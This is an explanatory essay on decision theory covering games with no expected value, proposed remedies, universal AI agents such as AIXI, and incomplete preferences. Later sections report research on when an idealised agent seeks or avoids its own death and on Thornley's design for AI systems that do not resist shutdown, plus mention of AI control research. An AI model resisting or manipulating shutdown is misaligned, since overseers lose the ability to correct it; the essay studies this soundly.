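An agent offered the Pasadena and Altadena games on the same series of tosses can see that Altadena is better, because it pays more whatever happens. But she can't work this out by comparing their expected utilities, because neither game has one. Sprenger and Heesen report a proof by Terrence Fine that an agent can satisfy a standard set of axioms and still prefer Pasadena. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover suggest that adding further axioms about preferences might settle what such games are worth.

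Some proposals compare the games directly, and others find a substitute for the missing score.

**Stochastic dominance** is the most cautious. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of utility, and more likely to reach some. This ranks Altadena above Pasadena even if each game uses its own coin, in which case Pasadena will sometimes pay more. But dominance can't rank two options if each is more likely than the other to reach some level. In the conservationist's original table, it doesn't rank releasing the moth above uprooting by hand, because releasing it might score 10 or −2, while uprooting is certain to score 0. To get that ranking, she would have to use expected utility wherever it exists and dominance only when it doesn't. Even then, dominance doesn't rank the Pasadena game above a guaranteed loss of a million, because the game carries about a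 one in 50 million chance of losing more than that.

Mark Colyvan's proposal, **relative expectation**, averages the difference in utility between two options instead of scoring each separately. Altadena's payoff is 1 higher than Pasadena's in every state, so the average difference is 1 and Altadena is better. The same method lets the conservationist compare her options despite the one-in-a-billion chance of the game. As long as the chance and the tosses are the same whichever option she picks, the game's payoffs cancel out, and releasing the moth is better than uprooting by about 4.

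Wilkinson describes a stronger version, which matches outcomes by rank instead of by state. It compares the options' medians, then the values that each has a 10% chance of exceeding, and so on, so the options don't need to depend on the same coin flips. In both versions, the comparison between Pasadena and a sure payoff of 0 is undefined, because the average difference is Pasadena's expectation, which doesn't exist. The same happens if two options give slightly different chances of playing Pasadena. Wilkinson considers this a serious defect, since anything that changes humanity's chance of survival also changes the probability of the far future that causes the problem.

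### The average of many plays

Kenny Easwaran scores a game by its *weak expectation*, the number that the average payoff is very likely to be close to after enough plays. More exactly, a game has weak expectation μ if, for any margin, the probability that the average differs from μ by more than that margin shrinks to zero as the number of plays grows. If a game has an ordinary expected value, its weak expectation is the same. The weak expectation of the Pasadena game is ln 2, and that of the Altadena game is 1 + ln 2.

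Easwaran defends using these numbers by arguing that an agent who keeps paying a little more than the weak expectation for each play will very probably end up behind. Since every play is alike, she shouldn't pay that price for a single play either.

"Very probably" is a weaker guarantee than ordinary gambles give. When an ordinary gamble is repeated, its average payoff eventually stays close to its expected value. Sprenger and Heesen note that the Pasadena average never does, and Easwaran himself proved that it is certain to take arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values. At any particular late stage the average is probably near ln 2, but at rare stages a single enormous payoff has moved it far away.

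Sprenger and Heesen object that the argument therefore works only if the agent may ignore sufficiently unlikely outcomes, and that she could then choose different ones to ignore. In a single play, the chance of losing on toss 22 or later is about one in three million. If the agent ignores these losses, the other losses have a finite total while the gains still grow without limit, so the game is infinitely good. If she ignores equally unlikely gains instead, it is infinitely bad. A defender of weak expectations could require her to treat gains and losses evenly, but Sprenger and Heesen reply that this assumes what the argument was supposed to justify, namely that one way of ignoring outcomes is privileged.

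*Expectations and choiceworthiness* uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that the weak expectation can be a very poor guide to a single play. An agent who plays only once has no long run in which the extreme payoffs could balance out.

Easwaran acknowledges in *Strong and weak expectations* that some games have no weak expectation. In the Agnesi game, for example, payoffs follow a curve that is symmetrical about zero but falls off very slowly on both sides. The average of a thousand plays is exactly as unpredictable as a single play, so playing more often doesn't bring the average closer to any fixed value. Wilkinson's model of the far future has no weak expectation either.

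Wilkinson favours a rule that does handle these cases. It orders a game's outcomes from worst to best, cuts off the same small probability at each end, and averages the rest. The game's *invariant value* is the number this average approaches as the probability cut off shrinks to zero. For Agnesi it is 0, because the game is symmetrical, and for Pasadena it is ln 2 again. Wilkinson defends cutting the two ends equally, which may look like another arbitrary choice, by arguing that no other way of cutting them would always give a symmetrical gamble the value at its centre.

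Wilkinson's extension of the rule to compare options directly violates the independence axiom, so mixing two options with the same third option can change which of them is better. Surprisingly, it also implies that if the far future is slightly more likely to be good than bad in the model, any increase in the probability that there will be such a future, however small, is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson expects any faithful extension of expected value to have the same implication. Even this rule might be unable to handle some gambles. In *Flummoxing expectations* (2024), Wilkinson shows that proposed extensions of the theory often fail to rank options even when the right ranking seems obvious.

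### Limiting the utilities

All of these proposals leave the payoffs unchanged. The alternative is to bound utility above and below. Every expected utility then exists, because the utilities of outcomes cannot keep growing in size to offset their shrinking probabilities.

Sprenger and Heesen support an upper limit on utility with an argument from the economist Robert Aumann. Without a limit, some prize is so good that an agent who maximises expected utility would give up a long and happy life for a minute chance of it. If the happy life is worth 100 and losing everything is worth 0, a prize worth more than 10¹⁰² justifies the trade at a probability of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Sprenger and Heesen, following Aumann, think no rational agent would make that trade.

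Only a bounded utility function ensures that every game like the Pasadena game has an expected utility. Diminishing marginal utility is not enough. If an agent's utility is the square root of the money she wins, and she treats losses in the same way, the Pasadena game played for dollars has an ordinary expected utility. But if we square the size of every dollar payoff and keep its sign, the square root undoes the squaring and the game again has no expected utility.

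The limits also affect what the game is worth. Suppose three agents value payoffs at face value up to a cap, beyond which further gains or losses make no difference to them.

| Largest gain that counts | Largest loss that counts | Expected utility of the Pasadena game |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.02 |

Given a choice between the game and a sure 0.5, the first and third agents would play and the second would take the 0.5. This disagreement is not a mistake if the agents' utilities really have these limits. It is a problem only for someone who hoped that the game had a correct value independent of the agents' utilities.

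Sprenger and Heesen prove that the disagreement disappears when the agents face the average payoff of many plays. They assume that every agent's utility is bounded, continuous and strictly increasing with money. As the number of plays grows, the price each agent puts on the average payoff then approaches Easwaran's weak expectation, which is ln 2 dollars for the Pasadena game. Agents can therefore use this number to price the average of many plays without having to pay it for a single play.

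| Rule | Altadena or Pasadena | Pasadena or a sure 0 | Agnesi or a sure 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic dominance | Altadena | No ranking | No ranking |
| Relative expectation | Altadena | No ranking | No ranking |
| Weak expectation | Altadena | Pasadena | No ranking |
| Invariant value | Altadena | Pasadena | Equally good |
| Bounded, always-rising utility | Altadena | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent |

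Bounding utility is the only one of these remedies that guarantees a score for every option, but it changes the agent's utility function. Nover and Hájek state their payoffs in units of utility, and they reject the reply that decision theory should consider only bounded utility functions. An agent with an unbounded utility function would still face the original problem.

### An agent that considers every computable world

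A designed agent might face games like these even if no one offers them. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) studies an agent that takes an action at each step and then receives a perception. The agent doesn't know the rule that produces its perceptions, so it assigns probabilities to possible environments. De Blanc proves that if the agent's utility is unbounded both above and below, no policy has an expected utility. If the utility is unbounded only above, each policy's expected utility is either undefined or infinite.

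The theorem makes four main assumptions:

- The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate.
- These probabilities don't shrink too fast. A program can calculate, from an environment's description, a positive number that its probability is sure not to fall below. For example, the agent might give the *i*th program on a list a probability of at least 1/2ⁱ.
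- Utility depends only on the agent's perceptions.
- A program can find perceptions that guarantee as much utility as we ask for, and for the result about undefined values, as much disutility too.

De Blanc considers the third assumption perhaps the most philosophically questionable. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about her perceptions of her family and friends but not about the people themselves.

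The proof relies on the fact that some very large numbers have short descriptions. The expression "10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10" takes only a few symbols to write, but the number has ten billion and one digits. A short program can calculate a number of this kind, find perceptions worth at least that much utility, and feed them to the agent whatever it does. Making the program slightly longer lowers its probability, but can raise the utility by a far larger factor.

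De Blanc defines B(*n*) as the largest number that any of the first *n* programs on a list produces before stopping. No program can calculate B, and for any function that a program can calculate, B(*n*) is larger for infinitely many values of *n*. A program can calculate a lower bound on the environments' probabilities, so infinitely many environments have a utility of at least 1 divided by their probability. Each of these adds at least 1 to the sum, as each outcome does in the St Petersburg game, so the sum can't converge.

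More experience doesn't make the expected utility exist. Whatever the agent has done and perceived so far, some of these programs reproduce that history exactly and deliver the enormous utility afterwards. Because such a program predicted everything the agent has seen, its probability never falls below its initial value.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid this problem, each of which drops an assumption. The agent could care about something other than its perceptions, in which case the theorem doesn't apply, though a similar one might. It could consider fewer environments. It could have a utility function that no program can calculate. For example, if the utility of a series of perceptions is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility has no upper limit but every policy has a finite expected utility. The fourth option, which he thinks may be the simplest, is to put limits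 on utility.

Limits on utility guarantee that every policy has a score, but not that any policy has the highest score. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that earns a single reward of 1 − 1/*t* if it first presses a button at time *t*, and nothing if it never presses it. Pressing at time 10 earns 0.9, and pressing at time 11 earns slightly more. Whatever time the agent chooses, it would earn more by waiting one step longer, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter rule out such cases by requiring utility to be continuous, which means that very late events can make only a very small difference to it.

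### Hypotheses that stop predicting

AIXI, Hutter's idealised reward-seeking agent, has a different kind of gap. It considers every hypothesis about its next perceptions that a program can express, and gives simpler ones more weight. Some of these programs make predictions for a while and then run for ever without making any more. AIXI can't leave them out, because no algorithm can identify all of them in advance.

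AIXI's probabilities may therefore add up to less than one. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses about its next perception, one that predicts a bright light and one that has stopped making predictions. AIXI then gives the light a probability of 0.5 and doesn't assign the other 0.5 to any perception. Mathematicians call probabilities that can fall short of one in this way a semimeasure, and they call the shortfall the semimeasure loss.

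The usual formula for AIXI's expected reward multiplies each predicted reward by its probability and adds up the results. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and leaving the missing probability out of the sum has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the agent's estimate of the chance that it will die, meaning that it will have no more perceptions and take no more actions. They prove that AIXI behaves exactly as if it might enter a state in which it receives a reward of 0 forever, although nobody specified this reward.

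As in the conservationist's case, treating a missing utility as zero makes the choice depend on where the scale starts. Suppose one action is certain to end the agent's life and another earns an average reward of 0.6 per step. The agent chooses to live, because 0.6 is more than 0. If we subtract 1 from every reward, living earns −0.4 per step but death still counts as 0, so an agent that knows its environment now chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that such an agent avoids certain death if its rewards range from 0 to 1, unless no action is worth anything, and seeks it if its rewards are all negative.

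They suggest that designers might use negative rewards as a safeguard, so that an AI system would shut itself down once it became capable enough. They add that an agent that wants to destroy itself would also be dangerous.

The longer AIXI survives, the more confident it becomes that it is safe. Suppose it starts by assigning 50% probability to each of two hypotheses, which make the same predictions except that one gives it a 10% chance of dying at every step. Each step it survives is evidence for the safe hypothesis. The probability it assigns to the dangerous one falls to 26% after 10 steps and 0.5% after 50, even if that hypothesis is true. Only its death could count against the safe hypothesis, and AIXI can't observe its own death. This doesn't apply to dangers it avoids. If it never walks off a cliff, it can go on believing that doing so would kill it.

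### Death or ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program that stops predicting may just be a bad predictor. On their alternative reading, the agent will keep having perceptions but has no idea what they will be, so the missing probability could belong to any continuation.

Each way of sharing out the missing probability gives the agent a different probability distribution. To get a single score from this set of distributions, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, a way of averaging that still works when probabilities don't add up properly. Here it equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. In effect, the agent assumes the worst possible continuation whenever its hypotheses stop predicting what comes next.

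If rewards can't be negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever. The two readings then give the same score, so the usual formula fits both. The scores differ if the agent can never receive a reward of 0.

Wyeth and Hutter illustrate the two readings with a "perilous" environment, in which the agent has two actions. Action 1 earns a reward of 1. Action 2 earns 2, but each time the agent takes it, the predictions have a one-half chance of stopping before the reward arrives. The first reward has a weight of ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on.

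The safe policy of always taking action 1 earns 1 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 1. The risky policy of always taking action 2 receives its first reward with probability ½, its second with probability ¼, and so on. If the end of the predictions means death, the risky policy scores

2 × (½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + …) = 2 × ⅓ = 2/3,

so the agent should play safe.

Under the Choquet reading, the lowest reward the agent can ever receive is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every step. Wyeth and Hutter state only that this raises the risky policy's score, but the new score can be calculated. The guaranteed reward of 1 at every step contributes 1 in total. The agent gets an extra 1 at each step for which the prediction of a reward of 2 survives, which adds ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ + ⅛ × ⅛ + … = ⅓. The risky policy therefore scores 4/3, and the agent should take the risk.

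Subtracting 1 from both rewards shows where the difference comes from.

| Possible rewards | Reading | Safe policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Death | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 2 | Ignorance, worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Death | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 and 1 | Ignorance, worst continuation | 0 | 1/3 |

On the death reading, the subtraction reverses the agent's choice. On the ignorance reading, each score falls by 1 and the choice stays the same, because the value that fills the gap also falls by 1. However, scores on the ignorance reading depend on the list of rewards the agent considers possible. If we restore the original rewards and add 0 to the list, the risky policy's score drops from 4/3 to 2/3, even if the environment never gives a reward of 0.

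The Choquet reading also has a computational advantage. If a program can calculate better and better lower estimates of the agent's probabilities and of a continuous, non-negative utility function, it can do the same for the Choquet score. On the death reading, this may be impossible when some rewards are negative.

This advantage is not a reason to expect the worst, and Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that treating the missing probability as ignorance "does not inherently justify pessimism" either. They suggest looking instead for a well-founded way to rescale the probabilities to add up to one. In the perilous environment, ordinary rescaling would remove the danger completely and give the risky policy a score of 2.

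When the possible rewards are 1 and 2, the agent prefers the risky policy whether or not it is pessimistic. The risky policy scores between 4/3 and 2, depending on how we assign the missing probability, while the safe policy scores 1. But if a reward of 0 is also possible, the risky policy's range widens to between 2/3 and 2, so the agent can't choose between the policies until it has decided how to treat the missing probability.

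## Options the agent can see but cannot rank

An agent can know what its options are and what each would lead to, and still be unable to rank them. The Pasadena game has no score because of an infinite sum, but ordinary choices can be hard to rank too. In *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, Bales, Cohen and Handfield imagine that your mother is gardening in a valley that is about to flood, while your father is picking mushrooms in the path of an avalanche. You can reach only one of them in time. You have a close relationship with both, and you do not prefer that either one live rather than the other.

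### Telling a gap from a tie

Having no preference between two options might mean that you are indifferent, which in decision theory means that you think they are equally good. Bales and colleagues test this by adding a small improvement to one option. Suppose the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims, but not to relatives of avalanche victims. If you have to lose your mother to the flood, you would rather have the counselling than not. So if saving your father and saving your mother were equally good, the counselling would break the tie and you ought to save your father, which most people would find absurd.

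Two options are equally good only if anything better than one is also better than the other. If you prefer neither option, and still prefer neither after one is slightly improved, the options are *incomparable* rather than equal, and your preferences are incomplete. This can happen even in trivial cases, such as when someone who can't choose between a picnic and bowling still can't choose after learning that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more.

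The test can't distinguish a person who has no preference from one who hasn't worked out what she prefers. It also assumes that indifference carries over from one pair of options to the next, which may fail if the person can't detect small differences. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, work out the exact conditions under which such cases reveal incomplete preferences. They conclude that the cases need not threaten rational choice, and arguably do so only if the person's ranking is complete. This makes sense because only a person with a complete ranking contradicts herself by failing the test.

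Decision theorists have worried about completeness from the start. According to *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009), Savage discussed how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness, and chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". This relation is always complete, since nobody prefers each of two options to the other, but it can fail to be transitive. For example, someone who cannot rank saving their mother against saving their father may still be unable to rank them when counselling is added to saving their father. Saving their father with counselling is then not preferred to saving their mother, which is not preferred to saving their father without counselling. Transitivity would require that saving their father with counselling is not preferred to saving him without it, but they do prefer it.

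Robert Aumann and the economist Truman Bewley both denied that rationality requires complete preferences. In 1962, Aumann developed a version of utility theory without the completeness axiom. Bewley, in work published in 2002, attributed incomplete preferences to incomplete beliefs about probabilities. The agent in his model has a set of probability distributions instead of one, and prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under all of them. Bales and colleagues add that people have finite minds and can't be expected to have consistent preferences over infinitely many possible outcomes.

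### One agent, several utility functions

Suppose the conservationist can use a chemical spray or release a beetle. The spray is better at clearing the cactus, but the beetle is safer for the native plants. She can't say exactly how much protecting the plants matters compared with clearing the cactus, so she scores each option with two utility functions, one that emphasises the cactus and one that emphasises the plants. A manufacturer then offers an improved spray that clears slightly more cactus and harms slightly fewer plants.

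| Option | Score if the cactus matters more | Score if the plants matter more |
|---|---|---|
| Spray (A) | 3 | 1 |
| Improved spray (A+) | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| Beetle (B) | 1 | 3 |

She prefers one option to another if it scores at least as well on both functions and better on at least one. She therefore prefers the improved spray to the ordinary spray, but has no preference between the beetle and either spray. No single utility function can represent these preferences. If we treated "no preference" as a tie, the beetle would have the same utility as each spray, so the two sprays would have the same utility as each other, even though she prefers the improved one.

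*A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* (2020) credits the general form of this representation to a 2004 paper by the economists Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok. If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apart from completeness, with continuity in a suitably strong form, there is a set of utility functions such that

X is at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for *every* function in the set.

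An agent with complete preferences is the special case in which one function is enough.

The gap is measured by how much an option must improve to settle the choice. The spray would have to gain 2 on both functions to be at least as good as the beetle on each. If the conservationist decided that the right utility function was a weighted average of her two, with a weight between 40% and 60% on the first, a gain of 0.4 would be enough.

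She could also take a simple average, which gives the ordinary spray and the beetle 2 each. Multiplying every utility in the second function by 10 doesn't change the preferences it represents, but it changes the averages to 6.5 for the spray and 15.5 for the beetle. A simple average therefore includes a judgement about how the two scales compare, which she couldn't make.

### A complete ranking that no utility function fits

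An agent may also be able to rank everything and still have no utility function. Suppose the conservationist cares first about how much native vegetation survives, and considers the cactus only when two outcomes are equal in that respect. Such preferences are called lexicographic, because they work like a dictionary, which orders words by their second letter only if the first letters match. She can compare any two outcomes at once. But if the amount of vegetation can vary continuously, no assignment of real numbers to outcomes can represent her ranking:

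1. For each amount of vegetation, she ranks the outcome without cactus above the outcome with it, so there must be a gap between their two utilities.
2. More vegetation is always better, so the gaps for different amounts can't overlap.
3. Every gap between two real numbers contains a fraction, so each amount of vegetation would need a fraction of its own.
4. There are more real numbers than fractions, so there aren't enough fractions to go round.

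If there are only finitely many outcomes, we can number them in order of the conservationist's preference, but expected utility still can't represent her preferences over gambles. She prefers keeping both the plants and the cactus to any gamble that would probably remove the cactus but has some chance, however small, of destroying the plants. A utility function that matched this would have to rate keeping both at least as high as keeping the plants and losing the cactus, but she prefers to lose the cactus. Her preferences are complete but violate the continuity axiom.

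A scoring component that returns a single number could not represent these preferences, though a program could easily compute them by comparing two numbers in turn. The second number would seldom matter, because two uncertain options rarely lead to exactly the same expected amount of vegetation.

### Rules for choosing

An agent with incomplete preferences can't always choose the best option, because there may not be one. Suppose the conservationist can also bring in goats, which score 1.8 on both functions, and currently plans to use the ordinary spray. Three common rules differ on what she should do.

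| Rule | Spray, beetle and goats available | Improved spray also available |
|---|---|---|
| Choose anything that no other option beats | Spray, beetle or goats | Improved spray, beetle or goats |
| Choose anything that is best on some function | Spray or beetle | Improved spray or beetle |
| Keep the current plan unless something beats it | Spray | Improved spray |

The first rule is the most permissive, but what it permits can depend on tiny differences. If one option scores 2 and 2, the rule permits an alternative that scores 1 and 2.001 but rules out one that scores 1 and 2. *A Maximum Theorem for Incomplete Preferences* notes that a sequence of unbeaten options can get closer and closer to one that is beaten.

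The second rule excludes the goats, which are not best on either function or on any weighted average of them. A good argument for excluding them is that if the conservationist tossed a coin between the spray and the beetle, her expected utility would be 2 on both functions, which is higher than the goats' 1.8. The philosopher Caspar Hare's theory, prospectism, works in a similar way to this rule, by considering the complete rankings that are consistent with an agent's preferences.

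But this means she prefers the coin toss to the goats, although she doesn't prefer either of its possible results to them. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes an axiom that forbids this: an agent should prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom is incompatible with independence if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of outcomes. It argues that this is a reason to look for a theory without independence, which would also mean no longer using the set of utility functions to evaluate gambles.

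A similar dispute concerns two closed boxes. A coin toss decides which box contains a voucher for the ordinary spray and which contains a voucher for the beetle. Someone adds a bonus to the left box, worth 0.1 on both functions, so the left box has an expected utility of 2.1 on both functions and the right box has 2. If the conservationist could see inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, however the coin landed. Bales and colleagues hold that an agent may choose any option whose result is not worse than any alternative's in any state, so she may take the right box. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she must prefer the left box because it gives her the same chances of better outcomes. An agent that represents its preferences with a set of expected utilities must also prefer the left box, since it has the higher expected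 utility on every function.

The third rule follows Bewley, whose agent keeps the status quo unless it ranks another option higher. The agent's choice therefore depends on which option is the status quo. If the conservationist had already planned to release the beetle, she would still release it.

### Trading down to something worse

The main argument against incomplete preferences is that other people can exploit an agent who has them. Suppose the conservationist has a voucher for the improved spray and is willing to choose any option unless she prefers another available one. A dealer offers her the beetle in exchange for the voucher. She has no preference between the two, so she may accept. He then offers her the ordinary spray for the beetle, and again she may accept. If she makes both trades, she has exchanged the improved spray for the ordinary one, which she considers worse.

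The dealer can then sell her the improved spray again. Gustafsson (2022) argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that if you prefer one thing to another, you would pay some amount, perhaps very small, to get it. The conservationist still prefers the improved spray if paying the fee lowers her utility by 0.05 on both functions. After twenty rounds, she has the same voucher she started with and has lost 1 on each function.

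The conservationist's preferences permit every step but don't require her to accept the beetle or the ordinary spray. Thornley (2023) stresses in *There are no coherence theorems* that money-pump arguments are not theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions that may be false. This argument assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still available, so when the dealer offers the ordinary spray for the beetle, she has to ignore that she recently gave up something better than the ordinary spray.

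If she keeps the status quo unless something beats it, she refuses the first swap and the dealer can't exploit her. But that rule can make her miss an improvement. Suppose she has a voucher for the ordinary spray, and the dealer will exchange it for the beetle and then the beetle for the improved spray. She refuses the first swap, so she never gets the improved spray.

### Remembering what was available

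Thornley proposes that an agent who has turned down an option should never settle for something she considers worse than that option. Under this policy, the conservationist can swap the improved spray for the beetle, but she can't then swap the beetle for the ordinary spray. She only has to remember that she could have kept the improved spray, and doesn't need a preference between the beetle and the ordinary one.

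*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) turns this idea into a general rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on a rule in Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* that first discards every option that another one beats, then every option the agent considers exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen's agent applies this to whole plans. It looks ahead, finds the acceptable plans, and chooses one that no other acceptable plan beat at an earlier stage. In the dealer's first sequence, the conservationist can plan to end up with the improved spray, the beetle or the ordinary spray. The improved spray beats the ordinary one, so she follows a plan that ends with the improved spray or the beetle.

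Petersen proves that an agent using this rule never carries out a plan that is worse, by its own standards, than another plan it could have followed. The result rests on several assumptions:

- The agent's preferences do not change, and they contain no cycle in which it strictly prefers one option to the next at any point.
- It knows what choices it will face, or at least has probabilities for them.
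- If it plans afresh at each step, the probability of an event must not depend on what it intends to do afterwards. Petersen shows that the agent can do without this assumption if it predicts its own later choices and works backwards from them.

The second assumption fails for an agent that is unaware of some of its future choices. Suppose the conservationist swaps the improved spray for the beetle and expects no further offers. The dealer then makes his second offer. Under Petersen's extended rule, she must keep the beetle because she could have kept the improved spray. She now always chooses the beetle over the ordinary spray, as though she preferred it.

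Petersen shows that there is a limit to this. If preferences are transitive and chance plays no part, the rule never forces a choice among options that are incomparable with one another and that nothing beats. He also gives a lower bound on how many options remain open, but only by assuming that comparability is also transitive. That assumption is demanding, and the cactus case might violate it. If doing nothing scores 0 on both functions, the conservationist can compare it with the spray and with the beetle, though she can't compare those two with each other.

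John Wentworth, an AI researcher, objects in the comments that the rule only moves the problem to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan at the start and then acts as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Petersen replies that an agent's behaviour after it has chosen doesn't show that the alternatives were unacceptable. A mule that can't compare hay with water will walk towards one of them, and we can soon predict which it will reach, but we can't conclude that it likes that one better. If we treated the conservationist as indifferent between the improved spray and the beetle, we would predict that she always chooses a slightly improved beetle over the improved spray, when in fact she might choose either.

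### Whether gaps are worth keeping

In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by completing them. Wentworth had previously defended the opposite view and credits Nate Soares with changing his mind. Their example is two friends, David and John, who have to share a pizza. They start with cheese and get three offers to swap it for another topping. They accept an offer only if both prefer the new topping, so together they behave like one agent with two utility functions.

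Suppose each offer is equally likely to be any of the four toppings other than cheese. Then there are 64 equally likely sequences of offers.

| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | Final pizzas out of 64, without a deal | Final pizzas out of 64, with a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
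| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 |

Without a deal, John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. In the deal, John agrees to accept anchovy for mushroom. David agrees to let a random draw, made before the first offer, decide whether he will accept pepperoni for anchovy, with a two-thirds chance that he will. At that probability, the chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same, so the deal only replaces some mushroom pizzas with pepperoni. Each friend's expected utility rises from 3.23 to 3.28.

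Wentworth and Lorell think something similar is possible whenever an agent prefers one option to another and can't compare either with a third. They conclude that such an agent has an incentive to complete its preferences, and that only preferences a utility function can represent are stable. They describe their argument as an intuitive sketch. They assume that David and John have the same beliefs about future offers, and that the two consider those offers when making the deal but ignore them while trading. One commenter uses the example of irreversible choices to point out that the deal is useless if nobody will ever offer pepperoni for anchovy.

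Thornley replies in the comments that the argument works only against agents that refuse swaps without looking ahead. He proposes the Caprice Rule, which forbids a sequence of trades if another available sequence would do at least as well on every utility function and better on one. Suppose David and John have mushroom and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Keeping the mushroom is worse for both of them than ending up with pepperoni, so the rule has them make at least the first swap without a deal. They may then stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni, since neither beats the other. If they don't look ahead, they won't realise that they have missed the pepperoni, so missing it gives them no reason to change. The argument still applies to a far-sighted designer building a short-sighted agent, but Thornley points out that the designer may have reasons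 to want gaps in the agent's preferences.

Wentworth answers that real agents look ahead without knowing which trades they will get. Thornley then extends his rule to probabilities. Suppose the conservationist has the ordinary spray and thinks that if she swaps it for the beetle, there is a 50% chance the dealer will offer her the improved spray, which she would take. Swapping has an expected utility of ½ × 3.1 + ½ × 1 = 2.05 on the first function and ½ × 1.1 + ½ × 3 = 2.05 on the second. Keeping the ordinary spray has utilities of 3 and 1. Swapping is therefore worse on the first function and better on the second, so she has no preference between the two, and neither would be a mistake.

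The two sides disagree less than they seem to. For David and John, always refusing is worse on both utility functions than following the deal, so an agent that compares whole plans would reject that plan too. And if an agent can randomise between plans, any plan that no other plan beats maximises some weighted average of its utility functions. Wentworth and Lorell are therefore right that a sensible agent's behaviour in any one sequence of choices will look like utility maximisation. But the agent's preferences needn't determine the weights, and it could have chosen another unbeaten plan that fits different weights. The agent can avoid bad plans without permanently closing the gaps in its preferences, but avoiding bad plans may not give it a reason to keep those gaps open. Thornley acknowledges that he hasn't solved this problem.

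The question matters for Thornley's own proposal for designing AI systems that don't resist being shut down. His agents would have no preference between outcomes in which someone presses the shutdown button at different times, even if one outcome were slightly improved. They would therefore have no reason to spend resources on hastening or preventing the press, but could still prefer better results to worse ones for any given shutdown time. The proposal depends on these gaps in the agent's preferences lasting. It also places conditions on how the agent chooses, because a rule that allows any plan to which the agent prefers no alternative could allow one that interferes with the button.

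### When unawareness causes the gap

The conservationist couldn't rank the spray and the beetle because she was unsure how to weigh two things she understood. In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that an agent can also be unable to rank options because she is unaware of too many of their possible consequences.

DiGiovanni starts from the premise that any possibility we can name, including the catch-all, is a vague description of many more specific ones. An agent could make these descriptions precise in many ways, with different probabilities and values, and may have no good reason to choose one of them. He therefore gives each option a set of expected values, one for every reasonable way of making the descriptions precise. One option is better than another only if it has a higher expected value under every one of these ways.

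In the moth example, the third state, "something else", had a probability of 0.1 and an unknown utility x. Releasing the moth scored 3.6 + 0.1x, and uprooting scored 0. If any value of x from −100 to −5 is reasonable, releasing the moth scores anything from −6.4 to 3.1, so the two options are incomparable by DiGiovanni's rule. The conservationist could rank them by averaging over the possible values of x, but she would need a reason for her weights.

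DiGiovanni's main target is impartial altruism, which counts the welfare of everyone who will ever exist. One of his examples is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad goals. The research might reduce the chance that AI systems disempower humanity, but it might also make AI companies complacent. He supposes that it could change the probability of this disempowerment by somewhere between −2 and +1 percentage points. He admits he made these numbers up and says that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for anything more precise.

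In *Cluelessness* (2026), DiGiovanni argues that impartial altruism gives an agent no reason to prefer any action to any other. On his account, she needs to argue that an idealised version of herself would assign one action a higher expected value before she can prefer it on impartial grounds. She can't do this if her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, and he claims that it is too coarse for every pair of actions. The conclusion doesn't favour doing nothing, because that is also incomparable with the alternatives, and it doesn't affect her other moral reasons.

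Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that unawareness challenges precise expected values no more than normal uncertainty does, since in both cases we lack information about what will happen. DiGiovanni replies that under normal uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes we are weighing. Others suggest that the consequences we are unaware of should cancel out, because we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether they are good or bad is different from knowing that the two possibilities balance exactly. Discovering a new harm may be evidence about what else we have missed, and the possibilities we happen to think of may be a biased sample.

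A harder objection, which DiGiovanni attributes to Richard Ngo, is that we make justified choices in everyday life despite being unaware of many things. DiGiovanni says everyday choices are different because we understand the mechanisms involved and have a record of success in similar cases. Two options become incomparable when the verdict depends on arbitrary decisions about how to fill in the details. This gives the conservationist some hope, since she can study moths and visit places that have had plagues. But it also means the argument depends on which ways of filling in the details are reasonable.

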